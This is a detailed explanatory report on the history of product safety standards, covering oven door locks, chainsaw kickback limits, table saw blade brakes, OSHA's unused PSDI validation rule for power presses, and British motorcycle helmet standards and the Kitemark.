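Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2025) lists exceptions to the rule for ovens mounted above a cooktop, many built-in models and ovens for commercial use only. Manufacturers can also use a lock that works only during heating and for 30 minutes afterwards, when the food is most likely to be hot. Sharp's *UL923 Child-Resistant Door Lock Information* describes such a lock, which the user releases by pressing a button before opening the door as usual.

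Owners can switch the lock off. UL required this option so that people with limited mobility could use their ovens, and on many Sharp models switching the lock off takes only a three-digit code. The lock then stays off, even after a power cut, until somebody turns it back on. The new doors should still prevent many burns, but the number will depend on how many parents leave the lock on and how quickly families replace their old ovens.

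## Chainsaw kickback and the voluntary standard

The federal government wrote the leakage limit for microwave ovens itself, but the kickback limit for chainsaws came from a voluntary standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had threatened to write its own limit, then dropped the plan in 1985 after manufacturers accepted the voluntary one. No federal rule required compliance, but by 1986 virtually every new saw met the standard.

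The hazard was kickback, a sudden movement of the saw towards the person holding it. A chainsaw's chain runs around a long, flat guide bar, moving away from the engine along the top and back towards it underneath. If the upper part of the bar's nose touches a branch or log, a link of the chain can tip and jam in the wood. The chain then pushes against the wood, and the reaction throws the bar up and back. By 1978 the CPSC had received reports of 30 chainsaw deaths in about five years, most from cuts to major blood vessels in the neck.

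The operator has almost no time to respond. *Evaluation of Chain Saw Simulated Kickback Modes* (Robinson, 1984), a National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) study for the CPSC, explains that the kickback energy comes from the engine's spinning parts and a few more power strokes while the chain is caught. Releasing the throttle once the chain is caught is too late. Researchers generally assume that a person needs at least 100 to 200 milliseconds to begin a deliberate reaction.

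Wood can also close on the chain along the top of the bar and drive the saw straight back, which is called pinch kickback. The American standard's angle limit dealt with rotational kickback, not pinch kickback.

### What each safety device does

Low-kickback chain has extra links or a lower profile, which make the cutting links less likely to tip and jam. When CPSC staff tried a prototype on five saws in 1980, it reduced kickback energy by up to 74 per cent. But chain wears out, and regular users may replace it twice a year. A saw can lose this protection if its owner buys ordinary chain.

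A reduced-kickback guide bar usually has a narrower nose, which leaves less of the chain exposed where kickback starts. A tip guard covers the nose completely, but it also prevents cutting with the tip, which gives people a reason to take it off. The questionnaire in the CPSC's *Investigation Guideline* (2005) asks accident victims how often they used the guard and when they removed it.

The hand guard sits in front of the front handle and keeps a slipping left hand off the chain. It doesn't reduce kickback, but on saws with a chain brake it is also the brake lever.

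The brake stops the chain, so a saw that still reaches the operator is less likely to cut. A manual brake works when the operator's hand hits the lever, while an automatic one can also respond to the saw's sudden acceleration. In the six tests Robinson timed, the lever began to move 20 to 50 milliseconds after the saw touched the wood. The chain stopped after 90 to 140 milliseconds, when the saw had turned 20 to 24 degrees. When the brake triggers, it can therefore stop the chain at about the time a person would start to react.

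The brakes often failed to trigger, though. Manual brakes worked in only 17 of 47 simulated kickbacks, even though Robinson had positioned the operators so that their left hands were closer to the lever. Automatic brakes worked in 11 of 21, not counting a saw whose mechanism seemed badly adjusted. These results are a good reason not to rely on a brake alone, but they don't measure how often brakes fail in real accidents, because only two operators took part and the kickbacks were artificial.

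### The manufacturers' first draft fails

In 1977 John Purtle, an Arkansas lawyer, petitioned the CPSC for a mandatory kickback standard. Almost 40,000 people went to emergency rooms with chainsaw injuries that year, 47 per cent more than in 1975. In 1978 the CPSC decided instead to work with the Chain Saw Manufacturers Association on a voluntary standard, but kept the option of a mandatory one in case the work went badly.

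A review board of industry and consumer representatives, with a nonvoting member from the CPSC, was to write the rules. *The Chain Saw and the Regulator* (1989), a legal history of the project, notes that Commissioner Pittle feared the timetable would mainly give more time to manufacturers that weren't ready to add safety features.

On 11 December 1979 a majority of the board refused to support the manufacturers' draft because it needed more testing. The joint effort ended early in 1980. In June the commissioners voted unanimously to start work on a mandatory standard, but gave their staff until 15 July to see whether a voluntary agreement was still possible.

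The CPSC's *Commission Approves Mandatory Approach Toward Reducing Chain Saw Injuries From "Kickback"* (1980) reported that chainsaw injuries treated in emergency rooms rose from 29,000 in 1976 to 53,000 in 1979. Including injuries treated elsewhere, the 1979 total was about 105,000, of which kickback accounted for about 24,000. Some of the increase probably came from growing ownership, since Americans were buying about 3 million saws a year, many to cut firewood, so the figures don't show that each saw had become more dangerous.

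According to the same announcement, nearly all foreign chainsaw standards required chain brakes and other safety devices. Most American manufacturers offered these devices as standard equipment on saws sold in Canada, Western Europe and other foreign markets, but generally sold brakes as optional extras at home. Their foreign sales would have made it hard for them to argue that the devices were impractical.

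### Congress tells the CPSC to defer

Congress amended the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1981, while the CPSC was working on its chainsaw rule. The amendment required the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own if compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or "adequately reduce the risk of injury" and substantial compliance was likely. This goes further than citing a private standard in a federal rule, because the standard stays voluntary when the CPSC defers to it.

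The amendments also required a three-stage process for new rules, beginning with an advance notice, so the CPSC had to withdraw its May 1981 notice and publish a new one in May 1982.

*The Chain Saw and the Regulator* quotes a legal scholar named Klayman, who argued in 1982 that manufacturers would now have less reason to compete on safety. That was a reasonable worry, but the law still let the CPSC issue a mandatory standard if the industry's version was too weak or too few companies followed it. This gave manufacturers a reason to produce a standard the CPSC would accept.

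### From kickback energy to a 45-degree limit

The manufacturers and the CPSC also had to agree on how to measure kickback. They already had a machine that drove a piece of wood into the nose of a running saw at a controlled speed and angle and measured the energy of the kickback. But the risk to the operator depends on how far the saw turns, which is also affected by the saw's shape and the person holding it.

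Both sides therefore filmed volunteers holding saws during artificial kickbacks, at 500 to 600 frames a second. The manufacturers had the volunteer push a running saw into a fixed piece of wood. This almost always produced a large kickback, but the volunteer controlled the speed and sometimes lifted the saw just before contact, which exaggerated the upward movement. The CPSC had the volunteer hold the saw still while a carriage drove the wood into it. This made the speed and angle easier to control, but smaller saws tended to swing sideways.

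To check the manufacturers' figures, a University of Maryland laboratory reanalysed ten of their films. On average, the manufacturers had attributed 56 per cent of the energy to rotation, and the laboratory attributed 61 per cent. These averages were fairly close, but the results for individual films could differ widely. For one film, the manufacturers calculated 12.0 joules of rotational energy and the laboratory 5.7. Vibration and sideways movement made the films hard to measure, and the two teams smoothed the data differently.

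The two test methods agreed fairly well when Robinson compared how far each saw turned about its centre of gravity. But this comparison used only the two CPSC volunteers who seemed most relaxed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if it had held across all the volunteers.

Robinson concluded that a limit on energy alone would be inadequate. A saw whose weight is spread further from its centre is harder to turn, and handles that are further apart give the operator more leverage. For the saws in the study, Robinson fitted this approximate formula:

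**angle in degrees = 30 × ln(0.55 × E ÷ d)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, d is the distance between the handles in inches, and E is the rotational energy from the machine minus the linear energy, in inch-pounds. The 0.55 is the middle of a range from 0.5 to 0.6. For a saw with 100 inch-pounds of this energy and handles 10 inches apart, the formula gives an angle of about 51 degrees. Increasing the distance between the handles to 12 inches lowers the angle to about 46 degrees, and reducing the energy to 80 inch-pounds instead lowers it to about 44.

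The American standard, B175.1, uses a more detailed computer model. The Outdoor Power Equipment Institute's *Internal Combustion Engine-Powered Hand-Held Chain Saws* (2012), a later edition of the standard, sets out the procedure. A laboratory measures the saw's centre of gravity and its resistance to turning, and records the positions of the handles and bar tip. It then runs the saw in the kickback machine against fibreboard samples and enters the results into a program that calculates the kickback angle.

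The 1985 edition limited this angle to 45 degrees for petrol saws with engines smaller than 3.8 cubic inches (62 cm³), including those consumers bought most often. The calculation assumes an average operator, based on ten volunteers, and a person with a weaker grip may be unable to stop the saw as soon.

The standard also required a front hand guard and at least two features that reduce the risk of kickback, such as low-kickback chain, a chain brake, a reduced-kickback bar or a tip guard. UL's standard for electric chainsaws was to require the same safety features.

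In 1985 the CPSC voted 3 to 0 to end work on a mandatory standard. Its staff estimated that more than 90 per cent of manufacturers' saws already complied and that the new features would add little or nothing to the average price. The staff expected kickback injuries to fall by 70 to 80 per cent.

### Canada's forestry standards

CSA Group, the Canadian standards body, began in 1919 as the Canadian Engineering Standards Association. Its main chainsaw safety standard is Z62.1, and a separate one, Z62.3, covers kickback. According to CSA Group's *Chain saw kickback* (2011), Z62.3 arose from deaths and injuries in the Canadian forest industry. It applies to petrol saws with engines of up to 80 cm³, so it covers some saws that exceeded the 1985 American limit.

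The committee first planned to test the chain alone, without a brake or any other device, which would have shown whether a chain sold as "low-kickback" deserved the name. But people normally buy a complete saw, so the committee decided to test both complete saws and replacement chains. The first edition of the standard appeared in 1990.

Testing a replacement chain is difficult because the result depends partly on the saw. The committee addressed this with a generic kickback unit, a test device that stands in for a range of real saws. It took four designs and more than five years to develop, and experienced North American laboratories compared results to check that it matched the originals. The 2012 American standard also uses it. The 2011 Canadian edition lowered the kickback limits for some classes of saw and added a hardness test for the fibreboard, because differences in the board could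 change the result.

### What happened to injuries

The forecast of a 70 to 80 per cent fall was for kickback injuries, but most later figures cover chainsaw injuries of every kind:

| Year or annual average | Emergency-room injuries | All medically treated injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 29,000 | No figure |
| 1979 | 53,000 | 105,000 |
| 2001 | 30,150 | 66,970 |
| 2002 | 25,560 | No figure |
| 2009–2013 | 23,179 | No figure |
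| 2018–2022 | About 25,600 | No figure |

The 2001 figures come from the CPSC's *The Hazard Screening Project*, which reported that emergency-room injuries in 2002 were about half the 1985 number. The average for 2009–2013 is from Clemson University. The last row is calculated from *Occupational and Nonoccupational Chainsaw Injuries in the United States* (2025). It excludes injuries at work and includes an unusually high number in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Injuries seem to have fallen substantially by 2002 and then levelled off.

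Kickback injuries probably fell by less than the CPSC had predicted. In 2005 it estimated that kickback caused about 20 per cent of chainsaw injuries. Applied to the 2001 total, that share gives about 13,400 kickback injuries, roughly 40 per cent fewer than the 22,000 in 1982. The lower emergency-room count for 2002 implies a fall of nearly half. These are rough calculations from survey estimates, and critics have questioned the CPSC's injury data, but the figures would have to be badly wrong for the fall to have reached 70 per cent.

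Older saws should have delayed the improvement. In 1985 about 15 million saws without low-kickback chain were still in use, and the CPSC suggested that their owners switch to it. The agency estimated that a chainsaw had a useful life of nine years. If one in nine of the remaining old saws went out of use each year, about 2 million would have been left by 2002. Those saws could account for some of the remaining injuries, but probably not for most of the gap between the forecast and the result. Some owners of newer saws may also have replaced low-kickback chain with ordinary chain.

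Other chainsaw injuries fell too, by about a third between 1979 and 2001 on the same assumptions. A limit on kickback can't explain that, although hand guards and brakes may have prevented some of these injuries. Americans may also have owned fewer saws. *The Chain Saw and the Regulator* reports 22 million saws in American homes in 1986, while the CPSC later estimated 17.3 million in use, counting only petrol saws.

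The voluntary standard probably did prevent injuries, because it required devices that reduce kickback and nearly all new saws complied. But according to the CPSC's 2005 assessment, kickback still caused almost half of chainsaw deaths. The CPSC also thought many of the remaining injuries might come from "an inherently dangerous product performing its function properly", which no product standard could easily prevent.

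### Table saws and the blade brake

Table saws show what can happen when manufacturers don't agree to adopt a safety device. In a statement on the CPSC's later proposal, Commissioner Mohorovic describes how Steve Gass, an inventor and lawyer with a doctorate in physics, developed SawStop in the early 2000s. SawStop uses sensors to detect flesh touching the blade and stops the blade almost at once, which saves the finger but may destroy the blade.

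Gass tried to license the system to saw manufacturers, but the talks failed. In 2003 he and his partners asked the CPSC to require this kind of technology, and the following year SawStop began selling its own saw.

The CPSC began work on a rule in 2011. Its 2017 proposal would have limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a probe standing in for a finger moved towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. The saw would have had to respond within 3.5 milliseconds, far faster than a chainsaw brake does. Like the 45-degree limit, this was a performance requirement, but few manufacturers had technology that could meet it.

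Table saws already had a voluntary standard, which required a modular blade guard. CPSC staff compared injuries in 2004–2009, before the requirement, with those in 2010–2015 and found no discernible change. Many older saws would still have been in use, so the comparison may have missed some benefit. But the CPSC preliminarily concluded that the standard didn't adequately address the injuries, so the 1981 law did not require it to defer to the standard. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to CPSC on table saws SNPR* (2024) cited the staff's estimate that table-saw blades caused about 32,000 injuries treated in emergency rooms each year between 2004 and 2020.

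The CPSC published a revised proposal in November 2023 for a federal table saw rule stricter than UL's voluntary standard. UL supported the proposal, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, while the Power Tool Institute, which represents saw manufacturers, wanted the CPSC to rely on the UL standard instead.

Manufacturers objected to the cost and to SawStop's patents. The Power Tool Institute's executive manager told a hearing that small manufacturers might go out of business and that the government "could be creating a monopoly", LAist reported. SawStop offered to make an important patent available to the public if the rule took effect. But the institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* responded that SawStop had many other patents and had sued a competitor, Felder, in May 2024. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table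 Saw Safety Rule* reports that most of SawStop's more than 100 patents had expired, though a single remaining patent could still block a competitor if it were broad enough.

Chainsaw manufacturers had an easier choice than table-saw manufacturers. They could meet their standard by combining several devices, many of which they already sold abroad, and the effect on prices was small. Table-saw manufacturers faced a more expensive change that might have left them dependent on a competitor. They also had less to fear from the CPSC, which had not issued a final rule more than 20 years after Gass's petition.

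The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, along with several unrelated ones. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* said that rules that imposed unnecessary costs or reduced competition without reasonably advancing safety were no longer priorities. According to the Federal Register (2025), the CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to regulate table saws.

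## Power presses and a required inspection that nobody offered

In 1988 OSHA allowed American factories to use a light beam to start a mechanical power press, provided an independent body checked every installation. OSHA had to approve these bodies, and it expected testing laboratories to apply. None ever completed an application, so only one company, which already had special permission, could legally use the technology.

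A mechanical power press cuts or shapes metal between the two halves of a die. The lower half sits on a fixed bed, and a heavy ram carries the upper half. A motor keeps a flywheel spinning, and a clutch connects the flywheel to a crankshaft that drives the ram down and back up. At many presses, a worker places each piece of metal in the die by hand between strokes. A worker whose hand is still in the die when the ram comes down can lose a finger, a hand or an arm.

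Some presses have a full-revolution clutch, which can't disengage until the crankshaft has completed a full turn, so nobody can stop a stroke once it starts. A part-revolution press has a clutch that can disengage partway through the turn and a brake that stops the ram.

### Keeping hands out of the die

The simplest safeguard is a fixed barrier with an opening big enough for the metal but too small for fingers. Pullbacks are harnesses that drag the operator's hands away as the ram descends. With two-hand controls, the operator must simultaneously press two buttons that are too far apart for one hand to reach both. A light curtain is a row of beams in front of the die. If a hand breaks a beam during the stroke, the press stops.

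Pullbacks and two-hand controls are tiring to use and slow the work. They also protect only the operator, so a colleague can still reach in from the side. A light curtain stops the press no matter who breaks the beam.

The curtain has to be far enough from the die for the ram to stop before a hand gets there. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.217*, the federal rule on mechanical power presses, uses this basic formula:

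**safety distance in inches = 63 × stopping time in seconds**

The formula assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. If a press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 63 × 0.2 = 12.6 inches (32 cm) from the die. If the brake wears and the press takes 0.3 seconds, the distance rises to 18.9 inches, and a curtain still at 12.6 inches is too close. No distance is safe on a full-revolution press, because it can't stop mid-stroke.

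The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, found that hand speed varies widely and thought young men were at greater risk than other press operators. The figure of 63 also assumes a seated operator, and someone standing might need a larger distance.

### The ban that came with the 1971 standard

The private consensus standard for these presses is ANSI B11.1, first published in 1922. OSHA turned the 1971 edition into federal law that same year. The standard allowed a light curtain to stop a press but not to start one, so the operator had to begin each stroke with a button or pedal.

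In presence sensing device initiation, or PSDI, the light curtain both protects the operator and starts the press. The operator puts the metal in place and withdraws both hands, and the press starts as soon as the beams are clear. This saves time on every piece, but it makes a faulty curtain more dangerous. Starting the press with two buttons keeps both of the operator's hands out of the die, while a PSDI curtain that failed to detect a hand could start the press with the hand still inside. The ban therefore had a sensible reason, although European factories used PSDI for decades.

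Interlake Stamping, a company in Willoughby, Ohio, asked for an exception in 1974. According to OSHA's *Interlake Stamping Corp. (Also Doing Business as Interlake Industries, Inc.)* (2014), the company had bought a 22-ton press with a light curtain and a brake monitor. It wanted to test Swedish and German reports that factories used PSDI with almost no accidents. In 1976 OSHA granted it an experimental variance, which is temporary permission to depart from the rule, and then kept extending the experiment.

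Interlake's president later said that PSDI had raised the presses' productivity by 30 per cent in the first five years, and that no worker had been injured while using it in 26 years. The injury record is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Interlake had only two presses with PSDI when OSHA visited in 2012. If it had run two throughout those 26 years, with one operator on each, the operators would have worked a total of 52 years. NIOSH put the rate for press workers at six to seven amputations per 1,000 workers a year, so the expected number over 52 years of work is about a third of an amputation. Interlake would probably have had none even if PSDI were no safer than the usual methods.

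### OSHA lifts the ban on one condition

When OSHA issued the 1988 rule, it predicted that PSDI would raise productivity by an average of 24.3 per cent per press and save industry about $162 million a year. It expected a net saving of $100 million to $129 million after the cost of equipment and certification. It also expected PSDI to reduce fatigue and protect people working near the press.

The rule allowed PSDI only on part-revolution presses too small for a person's whole body to enter the bed area, according to guidance reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023). The manufacturer or employer first had to certify the system. A third party approved by OSHA then had to validate that certification at installation and every year afterward.

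Industry and unions had recommended outside validation. OSHA expected applications from the private laboratories it already recognised for testing workplace products, and thought the annual checks would make the work profitable.

In its review of the rule, OSHA (2004) found that two organisations had written to ask for approval in the first 15 years. Neither replied when OSHA asked for more information. Interlake, still working under its old permission, was the only company in the country that could legally use PSDI on a mechanical power press.

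### Why no laboratory wanted the work

For the review, OSHA interviewed eight people from industry and unions, all members of the ANSI committees on machine tools or presses. The industry members all gave the same explanation.

The validator had to confirm that no single failure could injure anyone. But a press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission, and serious mechanical failures had occasionally hurt people. The makers of aircraft and microwave ovens face similar requirements, but they can add a second control channel or a second interlock, whereas adding a second light curtain to a press doesn't help if the brake breaks. According to the people OSHA interviewed, only pullbacks could protect the operator from such a failure, and even those didn't protect anyone else nearby.

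Liability made validation even less attractive. Injured workers often sued press manufacturers, and a validator would have been another obvious target. OSHA had assumed that the validator's risk would be limited because it was only confirming someone else's certification. A laboratory had good reason to doubt this, since it would have had to sign a statement about safety that it knew to be false.

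The job also differed from a laboratory's normal work, which is usually to test one type of product, such as a hard hat or an electrical wire, against a standard written for it. A PSDI validator had to judge the press, the light curtain, the controls and how the factory had put them together. A UL inspector can compare every extension cord on a production line with the same document, but presses last for decades, and two old ones may have had very different repairs and modifications.

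These explanations are plausible but second-hand. None of the five industry sources OSHA named came from a testing laboratory, so the review doesn't show which problem mattered most to the people who would have done the validation.

The small market may also have discouraged laboratories. OSHA estimated that American factories had 10,000 to 30,000 part-revolution presses. American manufacturers' shipments of large mechanical presses fell from 1,187 in 1996 to 611 in 2002, as buyers moved towards hydraulic ones. A laboratory would have had to win approval, train staff and arrange insurance before it knew how many factories would pay for its visits.

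Some of the rule's other requirements would have discouraged factories even if a validator had existed. Rockford Systems, a press-safety company, told OSHA that the annual bearing inspection required removing the crankshaft, gears and flywheel, which would stop production for one to five days. The rule also required a validator to approve adjustments to the brake monitor in advance. The people OSHA interviewed had similar complaints about the rule's technical details, but didn't think those details had kept PSDI out of use.

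### Injuries on presses that needed no certificate

While PSDI went unused, people kept losing fingers on presses with other safeguards. From 1995 to 2000, employers reported 774 injuries on mechanical power presses to OSHA, including 384 amputations and one death. The true numbers were probably higher, because OSHA's count left out some reports sent to local offices and some employers probably didn't report their injuries. These reports averaged 64 amputations a year, compared with a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate of 211, though the Bureau's category included some other presses (summary in the Federal Register, 2004).

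OSHA also sorted the reports by cause. These figures run from 1994 to 2001, with only part of the first and last years:

| Reported cause | All presses | Part-revolution presses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bypassed the safeguard | 193 | 87 |
| Someone started the press by accident | 138 | 54 |
| Someone was removing scrap | 136 | 66 |
| The safeguard failed | 135 | 60 |
| The press had no safeguard | 99 | 31 |
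| The press made an unintended extra stroke | 73 | 17 |
| The press itself failed | 33 | 23 |
| Other | 124 | 60 |

The table suggests that OSHA had aimed its strictest condition at the wrong problem. Press failures accounted for less than 4 per cent of the injuries, and bypassed safeguards for about 21 per cent. An annual inspection might catch a disconnected safeguard, but an operator can disconnect it again the next day. However, some employers didn't give the type of press, and employers didn't all describe causes in the same way. PSDI might also have changed these proportions, because a fault in the curtain could start the press.

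NIOSH pointed out that OSHA required no third-party certificate for any other press safeguard. A NIOSH study had found that a fixed barrier with a foot pedal was more hazardous than a light curtain with a foot pedal, yet employers could use the barrier and pedal without certification. PSDI required third-party validation, which nobody offered. NIOSH thought PSDI would be harder to defeat and less prone to human error.

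NIOSH also reported far more injuries on presses with other safeguards than on presses with light curtains. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knew how many presses used each method. If few presses had light curtains, there would have been few injuries on them even if light curtains were no safer.

Illinois's commerce department argued that OSHA already let a light curtain stop a press without outside validation, and that stopping a press was more critical than starting it. It saw no difference between the consequences of a curtain failing when used to stop a press and when used to start one. This is slightly overstated, because an operator using two-hand buttons still has some protection when the curtain fails. But an operator using a foot pedal has both hands free, and OSHA allowed a foot pedal to be used with a light curtain without a certificate.

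Judy Goodrich, a former OSHA employee who had worked on the press standard for 15 years, thought PSDI would prevent injuries caused by accidentally pressing a pedal or button. Employers attributed 54 injuries on part-revolution presses to accidental starts. An ordinary light curtain, which needed no validation, could have prevented many of these too. But PSDI also made the press more productive, which would have given more employers a reason to buy a curtain.

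PSDI might also have helped people who worked near presses. In Oregon's compensation records for 1982 to 2001, press operators made up only about half of the people injured by presses of all types. But those records include falls, strains and burns, which a light curtain can't prevent.

### What OSHA took from Sweden and Germany

OSHA modelled its requirement on schemes in Sweden and Germany, where the government certified this type of equipment, so factories had somewhere to apply. OSHA also required an outside check, but it relied on private organisations to volunteer and had no substitute when none did. A government certifier also probably had less to fear from lawsuits than an American laboratory.

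By 2004, European Union law had replaced both national schemes. It let manufacturers of presses and light curtains choose between self-certification and outside assessment, and had no separate requirements for PSDI.

American factories were already using PSDI on hydraulic presses, which OSHA's press rule didn't cover. OSHA had treated mechanical presses more strictly, partly because it believed that they kept moving when they failed, while other machines stopped. Two industry specialists said during the review that this wasn't always true. If a line breaks on a hydraulic press, for example, the ram can keep coming down.

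### How the law fell behind the standard

The ANSI committee could revise its standard without waiting for OSHA, and it had made three major revisions by 2001. The 2001 edition allowed PSDI on part-revolution presses, with safety requirements but without requiring third-party validation. Apart from the PSDI provisions of 1988, most of the federal rule still dated from 1971, when few presses had computer controls.

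The old text also gave workers less protection in some respects, according to Rockford's comments. The 1971 rule required one stop button for each part-revolution press, while the 2001 standard required one at every operator's station. Operators of a large press may be unable to see each other. The federal rule also exempted some controls installed before 31 August 1971 from its safety requirements.

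The federal limits on the size of openings in barriers had a similar problem. They came from research that the insurer Liberty Mutual did in the 1950s. New measurements in the 1990s took account of a more varied workforce, with more women, and led to slightly stricter limits. The ANSI committee adopted the new limits, but OSHA did not change its table.

Rockford also thought the basic formula for light curtains could put them too close to the die. The formula leaves out the time the curtain and controls take to respond and any extra stopping time the brake monitor allows. If these add 0.05 seconds for the press that stops in 0.2 seconds, the curtain should be 63 × 0.25 = 15.75 inches away, about 3 inches further than the basic formula requires. It should be even further away because a finger can pass some distance between the beams before the curtain detects it.

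Employers could choose whether to follow the newer standard wherever it was stricter than the law. But they couldn't rely on its permission for PSDI, which would have improved safety and saved them money, because the federal rule still required validation.

Copying the 2001 edition into law would have created new problems. George Schreck, who commented on the review, noted that the edition placed duties on equipment suppliers, so adopting it would have meant expanding OSHA's jurisdiction. It also didn't require anyone, even the employer, to certify that a PSDI system was safe. Schreck wanted OSHA to use the standard as a guide and keep some of its own requirements, but he agreed that OSHA should drop third-party validation.

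### From the 2004 decision to 2026

OSHA had asked for comments on four ways to change the rule. It could make validation easier, mainly by dropping the single-failure requirement, or replace validation with self-certification. It could also adopt only the PSDI section of the new ANSI standard, or update the whole press rule to match that standard. Five of the nine commenters favoured the full update, and OSHA chose it in 2004.

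In principle, this was the best choice, because it would also have fixed the other outdated provisions. But it was the largest job, and it made a simple change, removing a requirement nobody could meet, depend on a complete rewrite. Illinois had suggested letting employers who followed the 2001 standard use PSDI immediately, while OSHA worked on the longer revision.

OSHA never formally proposed the rewrite. In 2007 it asked the public 37 questions, including whether to extend the rule to hydraulic and pneumatic presses. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021) asked many of the same questions, including whether to drop third-party validation. By then OSHA knew of no factory in the country that still ran a mechanical power press with PSDI.

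Interlake had given up eight years earlier. In 2011 OSHA told the company to apply for a permanent variance if it wanted to continue. After visiting the plant, OSHA proposed additional safety conditions and later revised some of them. Interlake had reported no injuries in 36 years, but in September 2013 it withdrew its application, saying the requirements would be too costly, and disconnected its PSDI system. This ended the only legal American trial of the technology on these presses.

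The 1988 rule remained in effect. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information from businesses, so OSHA has to keep renewing its approval for the PSDI paperwork. It requested an extension in *The Standard on Presence Sensing Device Initiation (PSDI)* (2023) and, according to its list of official notices, another in September 2025, although it had known of no users four years earlier.

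In the federal regulatory agenda of July 2026, OSHA narrowed its long-promised update. It now plans only to remove the requirement for employers to report press injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. The validation requirement therefore still stands, 38 years after OSHA introduced it.

OSHA says the injury reports burden employers without significantly reducing injuries. Reporting alone probably doesn't prevent many amputations, but these reports are OSHA's only injury data specific to mechanical power presses. A separate rule requires employers to report every work-related amputation to OSHA within 24 hours, but when OSHA looked at those reports in 2021, it couldn't tell how many of the amputations had happened on power presses.

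## BSI, the Kitemark and European product marking

OSHA's rule for power presses depended on outside inspectors, but none came forward. European law doesn't require an outside inspector for most products, and it leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies such as BSI, which started with standards for steel and tram rails.

In 1901, British engineers led by Sir John Wolfe-Barry, the designer of Tower Bridge, formed the committee that became BSI. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *British Standards Institution*, Wolfe-Barry thought that agreed standards would speed up production and reduce costs; safety was not the aim. One of the first standards covered steel sections for tramways, and BSI credits standardisation with cutting the number of tram rail sizes from 75 to 5. Steel mills could then make longer runs of each size, and tramway companies could buy matching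 rails from more than one mill.

On 12 June 1903 the committee registered a trademark for rails that met the standard. This was the British Standard Mark, now known as the Kitemark. BSI dates the first licence to 1926, when the General Electric Company began using the mark on enamelled steel reflectors for light fittings. The organisation received a Royal Charter in 1929 and took its present name in 1931. In 1942 the government recognised it as the only body that could issue national standards.

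### Motorcycle helmets

After the Second World War, BSI put the Kitemark on consumer goods. By 1953 these included furniture, pressure cookers and motorcycle helmets, according to BSI's timeline.

Doctors already had good evidence that helmets worked. The neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns and the physicist A. H. S. Holbourn had studied more than 100 motorcycle head injuries. *Sir Hugh Cairns*, a biographical article, reports that helmets made of pulp reduced skull fractures by 75 per cent and hospital admissions by half. The army then made its motorcyclists wear them.

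Shops could sell civilian riders almost anything as a crash helmet. In May 1956 a coroner in Kidderminster heard that a motorcyclist wearing a compressed cardboard helmet had died with two skull fractures. The coroner thought such helmets gave riders a false sense of security, and the jury asked for standard ones. Hansard's *New clause helmets to be worn by drivers* (1956), part of the official record of Parliament, shows the local MP raising the case three weeks later and suggesting that BSI work out minimum standards with the manufacturers. Cairns's pulp helmets can't have been very different from cardboard, so buyers couldn't judge a helmet by its material, and someone had to test it by hitting it and measuring how much force got through.

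BSI published a crash helmet standard, BS 1869, in 1952. A later standard, BS 5361, *Protective helmets for vehicle users* (1976), set out which parts of the head a helmet had to protect and gave tests for shock absorption, resistance to penetration and strap strength. Most of these were performance requirements.

A BSI certificate didn't settle every argument about quality. In the same 1956 debate, another MP described a constituent who had died wearing a BSI-certified helmet. At the inquest, a motorcycle engineer called the helmet useless, while the manufacturer produced the certificate. The MP asked how anyone was to decide between them, and nobody in the debate had a good answer. One death can't show that a standard is too weak, because some crashes would kill a rider in any helmet. But the engineer might have been right, since a helmet can pass a test that is too gentle.

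### What made the mark compulsory

Parliament regulated the sale of motorcycle helmets long before it made riders wear them. In 1956 the transport minister, Harold Watkinson, refused to make wearing them compulsory, partly because the police told him they couldn't enforce it. Instead, the Road Traffic Act 1956 gave him power to prescribe satisfactory types of helmet and made it an offence to sell any other kind, as he told MPs that November (Hansard, 1956). While he consulted on the details, he advised riders to look for the Kitemark.

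According to BSI's timeline, government regulations made the Kitemark compulsory on helmets and seat belts in 1955. This can't be right for helmets, because the minister had no power to make such regulations until 1956. Even then, the law did not necessarily require the mark. *The Motor Cycles (Protective Helmets) Regulations 1968* prescribed helmets that conformed to either of two British Standards and did not mention the Kitemark. A manufacturer could legally sell a conforming helmet without a BSI licence, although a shopkeeper who feared prosecution would probably have preferred one with the mark.

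The law later required outside certification. The 1980 regulations and their amendments specified acceptable helmets partly by their markings. *The Motor Cycles (Protective Helmets) Regulations 1998* (1998) required a helmet made to the British Standard to carry BSI's certification mark or an equivalent from another approved body. Since 2000 manufacturers have also been able to use a United Nations standard, ECE Regulation 22.05, which has its own approval and production checks.

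The rule for riders is looser. A rider can wear a helmet that its manufacturer marked under one of several old British Standards, or one that could reasonably be expected to protect as well as a prescribed type. Some helmets are therefore legal to wear but not to sell, and riders don't have to replace an old helmet whenever the standard changes.

### How much the helmet rules helped

Many riders wore helmets before they had to. The share rose from 40 per cent in 1956 to 70 per cent in 1962 and 88 per cent in early 1973, according to figures quoted in a Commons debate in April 1973. Helmets became compulsory on 1 June 1973. *Paternalism in Historical Context* (Weston, 2023) says that deciding which helmets to require had taken two years of preparation. By December a minister put the share wearing helmets at almost 100 per cent.

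Deaths among riders of two-wheeled motor vehicles fell by 8 per cent, from 299 in July to October 1972 to 276 in the same months of 1973 (Hansard, 1974). A fall of that size is plausible when about one rider in eight has just started wearing a helmet. But the figures cover only four months of each year and are not adjusted for the weather or how much people rode. They are also weak evidence about the standard itself, because they don't separate the effect of better helmets from that of more people wearing them.

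A European research project, COST 327, came closer to testing the standards by studying 253 crashes involving helmeted riders in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1996 and 1998. The researchers found that helmets worked but could be much better. They estimated that a helmet that absorbed about 30 per cent more energy would have moved half the riders with the worst head injuries into a less severe category.

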